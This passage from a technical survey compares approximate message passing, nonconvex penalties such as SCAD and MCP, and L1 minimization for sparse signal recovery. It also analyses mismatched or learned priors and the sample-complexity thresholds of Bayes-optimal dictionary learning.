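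A common remedy is to solve the L1 problem first, use its solution as the starting point for a slightly smaller $p$, and keep lowering $p$ in this way. Zheng and colleagues studied an idealized version that chooses the best $p$ and threshold at every iteration. On the least favourable signals, it needs as many measurements as the best single $p$, so it hardly improves on L1. For the Gaussian example, just switching from soft to hard thresholding at the best moment lowers the requirement from 0.262 to about 0.256. The main benefit of the idealized version is that it finds a suitable $p$ without knowing the distribution in advance, although estimating the best settings from data adds some work.

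### Small and large noise

With a little measurement noise, AMP's best fixed point for any $p<1$ has error close to $\rho\Delta/(\alpha-\rho)$, the same as Bayes-AMP's. The idealized scheme with adaptive $p$ reaches this error from any starting point if $\alpha$ is above the scheme's noiseless worst-case threshold.

This leading term is the same for every $p<1$, which would suggest that $p=0.99$ is as good as L0. Zheng and colleagues therefore worked out the next term, for nonzeros whose sizes stay above some positive minimum. For $0<p<1$ the correction to $\tau^2$ is of order

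$$\tau^{4-2p}\,\big(\log\tfrac1\tau\big)^{2-p}.$$

This follows from the denoiser. Its threshold must exceed the noise peaks, so it must be of order $\tau\sqrt{\log(1/\tau)}$. The threshold is also proportional to $\lambda^{1/(2-p)}$, which determines $\lambda$. The squared bias on a nonzero coefficient of fixed size is proportional to $\lambda^2$. L0 has no such bias, and its correction is exponentially small.

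Ignoring the logarithm, the correction relative to the leading term is of order $\tau^{2-2p}$. Reducing $\tau$ by a factor of 100 shrinks this correction by a factor of 100 at $p=0.5$, but by only 9% at $p=0.99$. A penalty close to L1 therefore behaves much like L1 at any realistic noise level. The expansion does not cover Gaussian nonzeros, which can be arbitrarily small.

At high noise the order reverses. Zheng and colleagues proved that, if all the nonzeros have the same value, L1 has a smaller error than any $p<1$ once the noise is high enough, even when AMP starts from the best possible point. Shrinking an unreliable estimate then helps, as in the first table at $\tau=0.3$.

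### SCAD and MCP

The smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD) avoids both the jump and the bias on large coefficients. It equals the L1 penalty near zero, is constant for large coefficients, and joins the two parts with a parabola:

$$J_{\text{SCAD}}(x) = \begin{cases} \lambda|x| & |x|\le\lambda,\\[2pt] \dfrac{2a\lambda|x| - x^2 - \lambda^2}{2(a-1)} & \lambda<|x|\le a\lambda,\\[6pt] \tfrac12(a+1)\lambda^2 & |x|>a\lambda. \end{cases}$$

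The minimax concave penalty (MCP) is $\lambda|x| - x^2/(2a)$ up to $|x|=a\lambda$ and constant beyond, so it has no L1 section. Both penalties approach L1 as $a$ goes to infinity.

In the scalar problem with $a=3$, the SCAD denoiser returns zero for inputs up to $\lambda$ and soft-thresholds inputs up to $2\lambda$. Its output then rises with slope two until it equals the input at $3\lambda$, and it returns larger inputs unchanged. No convex penalty can produce this steep section, which resembles the middle of the posterior-mean curve. The steep section also raises the average squared slope, which can cause replica symmetry to fail but does not always do so.

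*Approximate message passing for nonconvex sparse regularization with stability and asymptotic analysis* (Sakata and Xu, 2017) mapped where replica symmetry fails. The data were pure Gaussian noise, so the task was to compress $y$ with few columns rather than to recover a signal. Replica symmetry held when $a$ or $\lambda$ was large enough, including at the conventional $a=3.7$ with a sufficiently large $\lambda$. The paper also proved that, for any penalty, replica symmetry is stable under the same condition that makes AMP locally stable. In simulations, coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time, stopped finding the global minimum at the same boundary. The smallest compression error the theory allows also occurs at this boundary.

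### The claimed recovery region

Sakata and Obuchi (2019), in *Perfect reconstruction of sparse signals with piecewise continuous nonconvex penalties*, applied SCAD and MCP to noiseless recovery of Bernoulli-Gaussian signals. The perfect solution is stable, including against replica symmetry breaking, when

$$\alpha > \rho + 2(1-\rho)\,\Phi(-\kappa),$$

where $\kappa$ is the threshold in units of the noise. The formula for the L1 line has the same form, but bias keeps $\kappa$ low there. With SCAD or MCP, almost all nonzeros lie in the flat part of the penalty when $\lambda$ is small, so $\kappa$ can grow without limit. The boundary then approaches $\alpha=\rho$, far beyond the Bayes-AMP line.

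Sakata and Obuchi describe this as overcoming the algorithmic limit of the Bayes-optimal method, in the sense that a stable perfect solution exists there and no competing phase traps the algorithm. But AMP reaches that solution only if it starts very close to it. At $\alpha=0.5$ and $a=3$, for relatively dense signals with a mean square of around 0.3, the initial mean squared error has to be about $10^{-2}$ for $\lambda=0.1$ and about $10^{-5}$ for $\lambda=0.01$. From an ordinary initialization, the error grows without bound.

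The zero-error fixed point of Bayes-AMP is also stable for every $\alpha>\rho$, so local stability is not an advantage over Bayes-AMP. With a sufficiently accurate starting point, Bayes-AMP would succeed throughout the same region.

### Annealing the nonconvexity

Sakata and Obuchi find a better starting point by beginning with a large $\lambda$, where the penalty is close to L1, and lowering $\lambda$ while AMP runs. At large $\lambda$ the fixed point is unstable, so the estimate keeps changing from step to step, but its error stays bounded. The error falls as $\lambda$ does, until the estimate enters the region from which AMP converges to the signal. In one run with $N=10^5$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\rho=0.28$, a density at which L1 minimization fails, they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1, with 20 iterations at each value, and the trajectory approached that region as state evolution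 predicted.

For denser signals, the path of fixed points has a gap. At $\rho=0.32$, there is no fixed point to follow for $\lambda$ between about 0.21 and 0.55, and the iteration diverges before it reaches smaller values of $\lambda$. MCP's perfect solution is stable over a wider range of parameters than SCAD's, but the largest density at which annealing reaches it is about 0.01 lower.

Gu, Sakata and Obuchi (2025), in *Perfect reconstruction of sparse signals using nonconvexity control*, located the limit of annealed SCAD at $\rho\approx0.297$ for $\alpha=0.5$. Because the path crosses a region where replica symmetry fails, they also tried a version of AMP that averages over many possible fixed points instead of following one. They chose the extra parameter that controls the weights in this average to make the diverging region as small as possible, which raised the limit to about 0.302.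 In a test with $N=3000$, this version recovered a signal at 0.302, where ordinary AMP diverged, but failed at 0.303. They also review earlier work in which a similar algorithm for the L0 penalty came close to the Bayes-AMP line.

The next table compares the methods for $\alpha=0.5$ and Gaussian nonzeros. The last column gives the fraction of the gap between L1 and Bayes-AMP that each method closes.

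| Method | Largest density recovered | Share won back |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.193 | 0% |
| AMP with hard thresholding, best threshold at each step | 0.226 | 27% |
| Annealed SCAD | 0.297 | 84% |
| Annealed SCAD with averaging over fixed points | 0.302 | 88% |
| Bayes-AMP | 0.317 | 100% |

Gu and colleagues report 0.309 for Bayes-AMP instead of the 0.317 given earlier. Using their figure would raise the SCAD shares to 90% and 94%. Exact L0 minimization would reach 0.5, but only through an exhaustive search.

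Neither SCAD method can cross the Bayes-AMP line, because each is a form of AMP with a different denoiser. For the same reason, neither can improve much on L1 for signals where Bayes-AMP does little better than L1.

Annealed SCAD gets this close to Bayes-AMP without a prior in its denoiser, but the user has to choose a starting $\lambda$ on the scale of the nonzeros and lower it slowly enough for the error to settle at each value. The choice of $a$ matters little. The averaging version needs more information, because Gu and colleagues computed its extra parameter from state evolution for a known signal distribution. Someone who knows that distribution could run Bayes-AMP instead. L1 needs no such schedule on noiseless data, and any convex solver finds its minimizer from any start. Annealed SCAD can diverge if the signal is slightly too dense, and its limit of 0.297 applies to random matrices,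 Gaussian nonzeros and noiseless measurements.

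## Sparse inference when the prior is unknown or wrong

The Bayes-AMP line assumes a known density, distribution of the nonzeros and noise level. In practice one has to guess these or estimate them from the same measurements. Noiseless L1 minimization needs none of them, so the question is how much of Bayes-AMP's advantage remains when the prior is uncertain.

### State evolution with a wrong prior

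Let hats mark the assumed quantities. AMP then applies $\hat\eta$, the posterior mean under the assumed prior, and computes it for an input noise variance $\hat\tau^2$ that may also be wrong. With the correct prior, the error $E$ and the average posterior variance $V$ are equal, and one recursion is enough. With a wrong one, Krzakala and colleagues track both:

$$\tau_t^2 = \frac{\Delta+E_t}{\alpha}, \qquad \hat\tau_t^2 = \frac{\hat\Delta+V_t}{\alpha},$$

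$$E_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat\eta(X+\tau_tZ;\hat\tau_t^2)-X\big)^2\Big], \qquad V_{t+1} = \hat\tau_t^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\eta'(X+\tau_tZ;\hat\tau_t^2)\big].$$

The averages use the true distribution of $X$. The recursion starts with $V_0$ equal to the variance of the assumed prior. If that prior has mean zero, $E_0$ equals the true mean square of $X$.

The example with no sparsity, where every coefficient is Gaussian with variance one and $\alpha=1/2$, can be solved exactly. Without noise, the correct prior gives an error of 1/2. Assuming a variance of 4 gives the same error, because for any assumed variance the posterior mean is the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. But the posterior variance under the wrong prior is 2, four times the actual error.

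A wrong noise level does more damage. Suppose the assumed signal variance is correct, but one assumes there is no noise when the true noise variance is 0.5. AMP then fits the noisy data exactly. Its error is 1, no better than guessing zero everywhere, while the posterior variance is still 0.5. With the correct noise level, the error would be 0.71.

### A wrong density

For sparse signals, the effect of a wrong density is easiest to see in the scalar problem. The table uses the running example, with Gaussian nonzeros, $\rho=0.1$, $\sigma^2=1$ and a known noise level $\tau=0.3$.

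| Assumed density | Mean squared error | Average posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0218 | 0.0101 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.0187 | 0.0187 |
| 0.5 | 0.0304 | 0.0457 |

Assuming a density five times too low raises the error by 17%, because the denoiser suppresses many nonzero coefficients. Assuming one five times too high raises it by 63%, because the denoiser lets noise through where the coefficients are zero. The best soft threshold has an error of 0.0220, so the denoiser is only slightly better than soft thresholding in the first case and much worse in the second. The posterior variance is less than half the actual error in the first case and 1.5 times the actual error in the second.

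Without measurement noise, a wrong prior does not change what is recoverable in principle. Krzakala and colleagues showed that the exact posterior still concentrates on the true signal for every $\alpha>\rho$. As the assumed noise variance $\hat\Delta$ goes to zero, the posterior weight near an exact fit with $k<M$ nonzero entries grows like $\hat\Delta^{-(M-k)/2}$, because each of the $M$ measurements contributes a Gaussian factor of height proportional to $\hat\Delta^{-1/2}$ and integrating over each nonzero entry contributes a factor of $\hat\Delta^{1/2}$. The sparsest exact fit therefore outweighs all others. The prior's assumed density and shape contribute only factors that do not depend on $\hat\Delta$.

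The argument works only if the assumed prior has a point mass at zero, which the Laplace prior lacks, and its distribution for the nonzeros covers all the values they take. The argument applies to the exact posterior mean, so it does not establish where AMP succeeds.

### A wrong shape

Krzakala and colleagues computed phase diagrams for AMP when it assumes a Bernoulli-Gaussian prior with the correct fraction of nonzeros, but the signal follows one of several other distributions. Assuming the wrong shape usually raised the number of measurements needed only slightly. But when the nonzeros were all $\pm1$, there was a narrow region where L1 minimization succeeded and AMP failed.

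The scalar problem shows how this can happen. Suppose $\rho=0.1$, the nonzeros are $\pm1$, and the denoiser assumes Gaussian nonzeros with the correct variance of one. Suppose also AMP estimates $\tau^2$ from its corrected residual as $\|z\|^2/(\alpha M)$, so the assumed noise level is right. As before, recovery requires $\alpha$ to exceed the largest ratio of the error to $\tau^2$. For this denoiser, the largest ratio is about 0.348, at $\tau\approx0.35$, compared with 0.329 for L1 and about 0.30 for the posterior mean under the correct prior.

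The Gaussian model assigns much of its probability to small nonzero values, but this signal has none, so the model shrinks inputs near 0.7 too much.

Seeding matrices still work when the assumed prior has the wrong shape, because exact recovery remains the deepest minimum. Krzakala and colleagues used the Bernoulli-Gaussian model to recover a signal of 10,000 entries, with nonzeros of $\pm1$ and density 0.4, at $\alpha=0.6$. In calculations with more blocks, the required $\alpha$ approached the counting limit.

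### Learning the prior with expectation maximization

One can choose the parameter values that make the data most probable instead of fixing them in advance. With no prior preference among parameter values, their posterior probability is proportional to the partition function $\mathcal{Z}$. Since $\mathcal{Z}$ depends exponentially on $N$, this probability has a very sharp peak for large $N$.

*Statistical physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* (2011), an earlier paper by the same group, combined this idea with message passing. After each AMP step, the algorithm updates the parameters. Let $\pi_i$ be the posterior probability that coefficient $i$ is nonzero, $\hat x_i$ its posterior mean and $v_i$ its posterior variance, and let angle brackets average over coefficients. The updates for the density, mean, variance and noise are

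$$\hat\rho \leftarrow (1-\hat\rho)\,\frac{\langle\pi_i\rangle}{1-\langle\pi_i\rangle}, \qquad \hat\mu \leftarrow \frac{\langle\hat x_i\rangle}{\hat\rho}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 \leftarrow \frac{\langle v_i+\hat x_i^2\rangle}{\hat\rho}-\hat\mu^2, \qquad \hat\Delta \leftarrow \frac{\|z\|^2}{M}\,\frac{\hat\Delta}{\hat\Delta+V}.$$

In the scalar example with $\tau=0.3$, an assumed density of 0.5 gives an average $\pi_i$ of 0.35. The first update lowers the density to 0.27, the second to 0.18, and further updates bring it towards 0.1.

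When the model is correct, the Nishimori identities imply that the average probability of an entry being nonzero equals the density, and that the average of $v_i+\hat x_i^2$ equals the signal's mean square. The first three updates leave the parameters unchanged under these same conditions, so the true parameters are a fixed point. Zdeborová and Krzakala describe parameter learning in general as imposing the Nishimori conditions iteratively. If there are several fixed points, they choose the one with the highest likelihood.

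The noise update stops changing $\hat\Delta$ when $\hat\Delta+V=\|z\|^2/M$. For large $N$ the right-hand side is $\Delta+E$, so the update makes $\hat\tau$ equal to the true $\tau$. But if the assumed shape is wrong and $V$ differs from $E$, the noise estimate is off by that difference, $\hat\Delta=\Delta+E-V$.

Krzakala and colleagues initialized the density estimate at $\hat\rho=\alpha/10$, the mean at zero and the variance at one, and averaged each new value with the old one to prevent instability. They tested the method on a noiseless signal of 12,000 entries with $\rho=0.25$, where the nonzeros had mean 1 and variance 0.5. With $\alpha=0.5$ and an initial density of 0.05, the estimated parameters and the error followed the predictions of state evolution.

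For Gaussian nonzeros, the algorithm always learned the correct mean and variance, even where it could not recover the signal. It therefore recovered the signal down to the same line as Bayes-AMP with a known prior. For other distributions, learning changed the line only slightly, because adjusting the mean and variance of a Gaussian cannot make it match, for example, a distribution with all its mass at $\pm1$.

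Vila and Schniter (2012), in *Expectation-Maximization Gaussian-Mixture Approximate Message Passing*, addressed this limitation by modelling the nonzeros as a mixture of Gaussians. The posterior mean still has a closed form, and expectation maximization learns the mixture's parameters. Two narrow components can represent nonzeros of $\pm1$, and many components can approximate almost any smooth distribution. Vila and Schniter report state-of-the-art reconstruction error and running time across a wide range of signal classes for most types of measurement matrix.

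### Estimating the prior without a formula

Nonparametric empirical Bayes does not restrict the prior to a family with a few parameters. It searches over distributions $g$ for the one that maximizes the likelihood of the data,

$$\hat g = \arg\max_g\;\log\int \exp\!\Big[-\frac{1}{2\Delta}\|y-Fx\|^2\Big]\prod_{i=1}^N g(dx_i).$$

In the scalar problem, the density of each noisy coefficient is linear in $g$, so the log-likelihood is a sum of concave functions and maximizing it over $g$ is a convex problem. In regression, the likelihood is a single integral over all the coefficients, and its integrand contains a product of $N$ copies of $g$, so this argument for convexity fails.

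*Gradient flows for empirical Bayes in high-dimensional linear models* (2023) shows that the estimated prior is still consistent as $M$ and $N$ grow, even if the search only comes close to the maximum. The result assumes that the prior is supported on a known bounded interval and that the matrix satisfies a condition.

Computing the integral remains difficult. *A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (Mukherjee, Sen and Sen, 2023) replaces the posterior with a distribution under which the coefficients are independent. The resulting prior estimate is provably consistent under mild assumptions. If the approximation also has one dominant optimum, the estimated posterior is close to the posterior under the true prior, and its credible intervals have the right average coverage. The method does not rely on sparsity. It also has no Onsager term,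 so it may be inaccurate when $F$ is random and $\alpha$ is fixed.

AMP can avoid the large integral because its input $r$ is already the signal plus Gaussian noise. One can estimate the prior from these $N$ scalar observations and use the corresponding posterior mean as the next denoiser. *Empirical Bayes PCA in high dimensions* (2020) does this for principal component analysis, where AMP estimates the directions of greatest variation in a noisy matrix. In that setting, the learned prior gives asymptotically the same error as the true one if the Gaussian description of the input holds and its noise parameters are estimated consistently. The same step can be used in AMP for sparse regression, but the paper's theorem does not cover that case.

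Hidmi and Weinstein apply empirical Bayes after the LASSO instead of inside AMP. Their ranking, described earlier, uses two estimated densities, one for the true zeros and one for all the coefficients. The main difficulty in the proof is that each estimate depends on all the LASSO coefficients. They show that, under suitable conditions, the trade-off between false and true selections is asymptotically the same as if both densities were known. Having to learn the prior therefore does not worsen selection in the limit, but the ranking still starts from the L1 solution and its noise level.

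### The minimax case for L1

L1 can be used without learning anything about the nonzeros, and in the worst case this hurts performance only slightly. The L1 line is the worst-case error of soft thresholding in units of $\tau^2$, and Donoho and colleagues extended this rule to AMP with other denoisers, each tuned to the density. They computed the lines for firm shrinkage (the denoiser of the MCP penalty) and for the minimax denoiser, which has the smallest worst-case error of all scalar functions.

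| Density | L1 | Firm shrinkage | Minimax denoiser | Bayes-AMP, Gaussian nonzeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.329 | 0.317 | 0.3025 | 0.208 |
| 0.2 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.355 |

The minimax denoiser needs 13% fewer measurements than L1 at a density of 0.01 and 6% fewer at 0.2. The ratio of their measurement counts tends to one as the density goes to zero, but it is still far from one at 0.01, the table shows.

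Donoho and colleagues confirmed these lines with 1,000 simulations at each setting. At $\rho=0.15$ and $N=2000$, the minimax denoiser succeeded half the time at $\alpha\approx0.411$, and soft thresholding at 0.437. The predictions for infinite $N$ are 0.398 and 0.428.

The minimax comparison applies to a denoiser fixed before seeing any data. A method that learns the prior can use a different denoiser for each signal. This helps little for the least favourable distribution, but it can reduce the number of measurements by 37% for Gaussian nonzeros of density 0.1. Vila and Schniter also argue for learning the distribution because the LASSO, though nearly minimax, has a much larger error than necessary for signals that are not the least favourable.

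### Which guarantees fail

With the correct prior, a stable fixed point of state evolution also satisfies the stability condition for replica symmetry. This follows from the identity

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{mmse}(\tau^2)}{d\tau^2} = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta_{\text{Bayes}}'(r)^2\big].$$

At a stable fixed point, $\mathrm{mmse}(\tau^2)$ rises more slowly than $\alpha\tau^2$, so the average squared slope is below $\alpha$. With a wrong prior, the squared slope no longer determines how the error changes with the noise. State evolution can then predict a fixed point at which small perturbations of the estimate grow, so the algorithm never converges to it.

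Assuming no noise when the data are noisy makes this more likely. If $\hat\Delta=0$ and $V$ stays positive, the fixed-point equation for $V$ requires the average slope to equal $\alpha$. A posterior-mean denoiser for a sparse prior has slopes well above one in its steep section, so the average squared slope can exceed $\alpha$. Estimating $\tau$ from the residual and changing the estimate more gradually help AMP converge, but they don't correct a wrong model.

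Zdeborová and Krzakala warn that any mismatch in the prior, the model or their parameters can break replica symmetry, typically when the assumed temperature is too low. The formulas for $E$ and $V$ then need not describe the exact posterior. Sun, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Mismatched Bayesian Inference for the Ising Model*, show an extreme consequence of mismatch in a different problem, inferring binary spins from noisy measurements of the products of neighbouring spins. If one assumes too little noise, or a prior temperature that is too low, there can be an "overconfident" phase in which samples from the posterior agree with each other over long distances but not with the true configuration.

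In sparse-recovery notation, the overlap $q$ between samples is then positive while their overlap $m$ with the truth is zero. Agreement between posterior samples is therefore not evidence of accuracy when the model is wrong. Sun and colleagues confirmed the phase in three-dimensional simulations but did not find it in two dimensions. They also showed that the data contain enough information to estimate the true parameters, and that doing so removes the mismatch.

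### How much of the advantage survives

If the assumed family contains the true prior, learning the prior adds very little error, because thousands of coefficients determine a few parameters. In the running scalar example with 10,000 coefficients, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the density has a standard error of about 0.005, which raises the mean squared error by about 0.02%. With only 100 coefficients, the increase would be roughly 2%. By comparison, the best soft threshold has a mean squared error 18% higher than that of the posterior mean. These figures assume that $\tau$ and $\sigma^2$ are known, but estimating each additional parameter adds error that also shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

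When the nonzeros are Gaussian, learning the prior's parameters by expectation maximization leaves the Bayes-AMP line unchanged in the large-system limit, so Bayes-AMP keeps its full noiseless advantage over L1. If the assumed family of priors is too narrow, more data do not help. For example, with nonzeros of $\pm1$ and density 0.1, inference with the correct prior would need about 10% fewer measurements than L1, but inference with the Gaussian model needs about 6% more. A flexible mixture prior can recover most of that difference if the matrix is close enough to random for AMP to converge. One can check the fit by predicting measurements held out from the reconstruction. Unlike the posterior variance, the error of these predictions reflects the actual reconstruction error even when the prior is wrong.

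## How many samples Bayes-optimal dictionary learning needs

When the dictionary is unknown, the estimator must recover both the dictionary and the sparse codes from the samples. Success depends on the sample ratio γ = P/N as well as on α and ρ. In 2013, physicists extended the replica calculation to this problem and obtained explicit sample-size thresholds. Later work showed that the calculation relies on a false assumption, so some of these thresholds are more reliable than others.

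### Counting equations and unknowns

Without noise, the data supply $MP$ equations. The unknowns are the $MN$ entries of the dictionary and about $\rho NP$ nonzero code coefficients. The positions of the nonzeros don't count, because there are only finitely many possibilities. Exact recovery requires at least as many equations as unknowns, so

$$MP \ge MN + \rho NP, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma \ge \gamma_S = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\rho}.$$

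No number of samples is enough if α is below ρ, which is also the counting limit for a known dictionary. Above this limit, determining a sample's code uses $\rho N$ of its $M$ equations, and the remaining $M - \rho N$ can help determine the dictionary. With 1,000 columns, 500 measurements per sample and 200 nonzeros per code, each sample leaves 300 equations for determining the 500,000 dictionary entries, so the minimum is 1,667 samples.

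Older guarantees required far more samples. Sakata and Kabashima cite one by Aharon and colleagues that requires $(k+1)\binom{N}{k}$ samples when each code has $k$ nonzeros, which is more than $10^{200}$ in this example. They asked whether the optimal estimator needs only a number of samples proportional to $N$, as the counting bound allows.

### Two coupled scalar problems

With a known dictionary, the theory reduces to estimating one noisy coefficient. Sakata and Kabashima's replica calculation leads to two such problems, one for a code coefficient and one for a dictionary entry. Let $q_D$ and $q_X$ be the mean squares of the posterior means of the dictionary entries and the code coefficients. If nothing has been learned, both are zero. At perfect recovery, $q_D = 1$ and $q_X = \rho\sigma^2$. The part of each measurement that the estimates leave unexplained has variance

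$$V = \Delta + \rho\sigma^2 - q_D q_X,$$

and the noise variances in the two scalar problems are

$$\tau_X^2 = \frac{V}{\alpha q_D}, \qquad \tau_D^2 = \frac{V}{\gamma q_X}.$$

A code coefficient affects $M$ measurements, and they are more informative when the dictionary estimate is good. A dictionary entry affects $P$ measurements, which are more informative when the codes are good. The errors then follow from the scalar problems:

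$$\rho\sigma^2 - q_X = \mathrm{mmse}(\tau_X^2), \qquad 1 - q_D = \frac{\tau_D^2}{1+\tau_D^2}.$$

The second formula gives the error for a Gaussian entry of variance one, because the entries of a random column of fixed length are nearly Gaussian. When the dictionary is known, $q_D = 1$ and the first equation becomes the fixed-point equation of Bayes-AMP.

### Success, failure and partial learning

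Without noise, these equations have three kinds of solution. In the success solution, both errors are zero. To see when it is stable, suppose both errors are small and σ² = 1. The unexplained variance $V$ then produces a code error of $\rho V/\alpha$ and a dictionary error of $V/(\gamma\rho)$, and these combine into a new unexplained variance of

$$V_{\text{next}} = \Big(\frac{\rho}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)V.$$

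It shrinks exactly when γ exceeds $\gamma_S$, the counting bound. Above that value, the free entropy of the success solution also grows without limit as the noise vanishes, at a rate proportional to the number of equations minus the number of unknowns. The posterior therefore concentrates on the true dictionary, up to the order and signs of its columns. According to these equations, the counting bound is both necessary and sufficient.

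In the failure solution, $q_D = q_X = 0$. Its stability determines whether an algorithm can start learning from a nearly uninformative guess. When both quantities are tiny, the equations reduce to $q_X \approx \alpha\rho\sigma^2 q_D$ and $q_D \approx \gamma q_X/(\rho\sigma^2)$. One round of updates multiplies $q_D$ by αγ, so a small amount of information grows only if

$$\gamma > \gamma_F = \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

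The middle solution has partial knowledge of both matrices. Eliminating $q_D$ from the equations gives the γ at which a fixed point with code noise $\tau$ exists:

$$\gamma(\tau) = \frac{\alpha\rho^2}{q_X\,(q_X + \alpha\tau^2)\,\big[\alpha - \mathrm{mmse}(\tau^2)/\tau^2\big]}, \qquad q_X = \rho - \mathrm{mmse}(\tau^2).$$

This expression tends to $\gamma_S$ as $\tau$ goes to zero and to $\gamma_F$ as $\tau$ goes to infinity. The middle solution disappears above the expression's maximum, $\gamma_M$.

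For α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, Sakata and Kabashima found $\gamma_S = 1.67$, $\gamma_F = 2.0$ and $\gamma_M = 3.84$. For a dictionary with 1,000 columns, 1,667 samples therefore contain enough information to identify it. An algorithm that follows these equations learns nothing below 2,000 samples and recovers the dictionary exactly above 3,841. The following table shows its accuracy between those two sample sizes. The table's middle column gives the cosine of the angle between an estimated dictionary column and the true one.

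| Samples per column γ | Cosine with true column | Code error, share of signal's mean square |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 2.48 | 0.61 | 78% |
| 2.90 | 0.78 | 59% |
| 3.45 | 0.90 | 39% |
| Just below 3.84 | 0.96 | 18% |
| Above 3.84 | 1 | 0% |

Just below the last threshold, the columns already point nearly in the right directions, although the codes still have substantial errors.

The range from 1.67 to 3.84 is the hard phase of dictionary learning. For very sparse codes at α = 0.5, $\gamma_S$ falls to one, but Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2016) found in *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization* that the algorithmic threshold falls only to two. This is the value of $\gamma_F$, which does not depend on ρ. Extreme sparsity thus reduces the number of samples needed in principle, but not the number the algorithm needs to start learning. For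 denser codes, $\gamma_S$ can exceed $\gamma_F$. At ρ = 0.3, $\gamma_S$ is 2.5, so partial learning begins at γ = 2, before exact recovery is possible.

### Why more samples eventually stop helping

At α = 0.5, $\gamma_M$ grows without limit as ρ approaches 0.317, which is also the largest density that Bayes-AMP can recover with a known dictionary. The two densities agree because the denominator of $\gamma(\tau)$ contains $\alpha - \mathrm{mmse}(\tau^2)/\tau^2$. This term reaches zero at some $\tau$ when α equals the largest value of $\mathrm{mmse}(\tau^2)/\tau^2$, which is the condition that defines the Bayes-AMP line.

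More samples improve the estimate of the dictionary, but each one adds a new code to estimate. If ρ is above 0.317, Bayes-AMP can't recover that code even with the true dictionary, so a middle solution remains at every γ. The dictionary error in this solution still falls roughly as $1/\gamma$ when γ is large, because $\tau_D^2$ falls at that rate. According to the equations, the learned dictionary can therefore become very accurate while the codes stay inaccurate.

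### Noise and a rough initial dictionary

Kabashima and colleagues found the same pattern with weak measurement noise, except that the errors above the thresholds are proportional to Δ instead of zero. The jumps shrink as the noise grows. Once they disappear, message passing attains the Bayes error at every γ. For α = 0.5, ρ = 0.2 and σ² = 1, the jump has disappeared at Δ = 0.01, where the noise variance is 5% of the signal's variance in each measurement.

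The absence of a hard phase does not make this noisier problem cheaper to solve. Solving the equations at Δ = 0.01 gives a code error of 39% at γ = 4.8 and 18% at γ = 12.5. Without noise, the corresponding values are 3.45 and 3.84. Even a known dictionary would leave an error of about 12%. Noise also makes it harder to start learning, since with σ² = 1 the threshold becomes

$$\gamma_F = \frac{(\Delta+\rho)^2}{\alpha\rho^2}.$$

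At Δ = 0.01 this is 2.2, and when the noise variance equals the signal variance it is 8.

Kabashima and colleagues also studied blind calibration, in which the learner starts with a noisy copy of the dictionary. The copy's correlation with the true dictionary is $1/\sqrt{1+\eta}$, where η is an uncertainty parameter. If the measurements are noiseless, this copy lowers the algorithmic threshold but does not change the information threshold $\gamma_S$. The algorithmic threshold falls to $\gamma_S$ as η goes to zero, provided that Bayes-AMP could recover the codes if given the true dictionary.

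At ρ = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the type of transition changes sharply near η = 68. Just below the algorithmic threshold, the error is close to that of knowing nothing if the copy of the dictionary is worse than this, but already low if it is better. The correlation at η = 68 is only 0.12, so even a poor initial dictionary can make a large difference if the algorithm uses it as prior information.

### Assuming the wrong density

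Sakata and Kabashima solved their equations for α = 0.5 and a true density of ρ = 0.2, with the learner assuming a density of 0.16, 0.2 or 0.30. The correct density gave the lowest error in both the dictionary and the codes over the whole range of γ, but the zero-error solution existed for all three assumed densities.

As with a known dictionary, assuming the wrong density does not change what is recoverable in principle without noise. The harm comes from solutions with positive error, where an algorithm can stop. These calculations assume replica symmetry, which is not guaranteed when the density is wrong. Expectation maximization can learn the density here too.

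### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

The replica calculation treats the entries of $Z = N^{-1/2}DX$ as jointly Gaussian. This is sound for a known random dictionary, because the measurements of a few fixed candidate codes are Gaussian when one averages over a Gaussian matrix. In dictionary learning, the calculation has to average over $D$ and $X$ together, and the number of entries in $Z$ is proportional to $N^2$. The full set of entries is not jointly Gaussian, even though any few of them are nearly so.

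Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising*, give a counterexample with standard Gaussian entries in both factors. Choose two rows μ and ν and two samples $k$ and $l$, and multiply the four entries of $Z$ where they meet. The average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Z_{\mu k}Z_{\mu l}Z_{\nu l}Z_{\nu k}\big] = \frac{1}{N}.$$

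The entries of $Z$ are uncorrelated, so if they were jointly Gaussian they would be independent, and this average would be zero. The average differs only slightly from zero for one choice of rows and samples, but there are about $M^2P^2$ choices, and their contributions add up to $\alpha^2\gamma^2N^3$.

This total has a visible effect on the singular values of $Z$. The sum of their fourth powers is approximately

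$$N^3\big(\alpha\gamma^2 + \alpha^2\gamma + \alpha^2\gamma^2\big),$$

and the Gaussian assumption omits the last term. At α = 0.5 and γ = 2, the true sum is 3.5$N^3$ and the approximation gives 2.5$N^3$. The product of two matrices thus has more unequal singular values than a matrix of independent entries, which is information about the signal that the 2013 and 2016 calculations ignore.

Kabashima and colleagues had conjectured that their formulas were exact, partly because the replica method and message passing gave the same answer. But both derivations neglect the same correlations, so their agreement was not an independent check.

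### Correction terms and a solvable test

Maillard and colleagues calculated the missing terms by expanding the free entropy in the strength of the interaction between the two factors. The second-order expansion reproduces the earlier equations. For dictionary learning, the first missing term is of fourth order. It multiplies four residuals around a four-entry loop like the one in the counterexample, and weights them by the posterior variances of the dictionary entries and coefficients involved. This term therefore vanishes when both factors are known exactly and can be large when both are uncertain.

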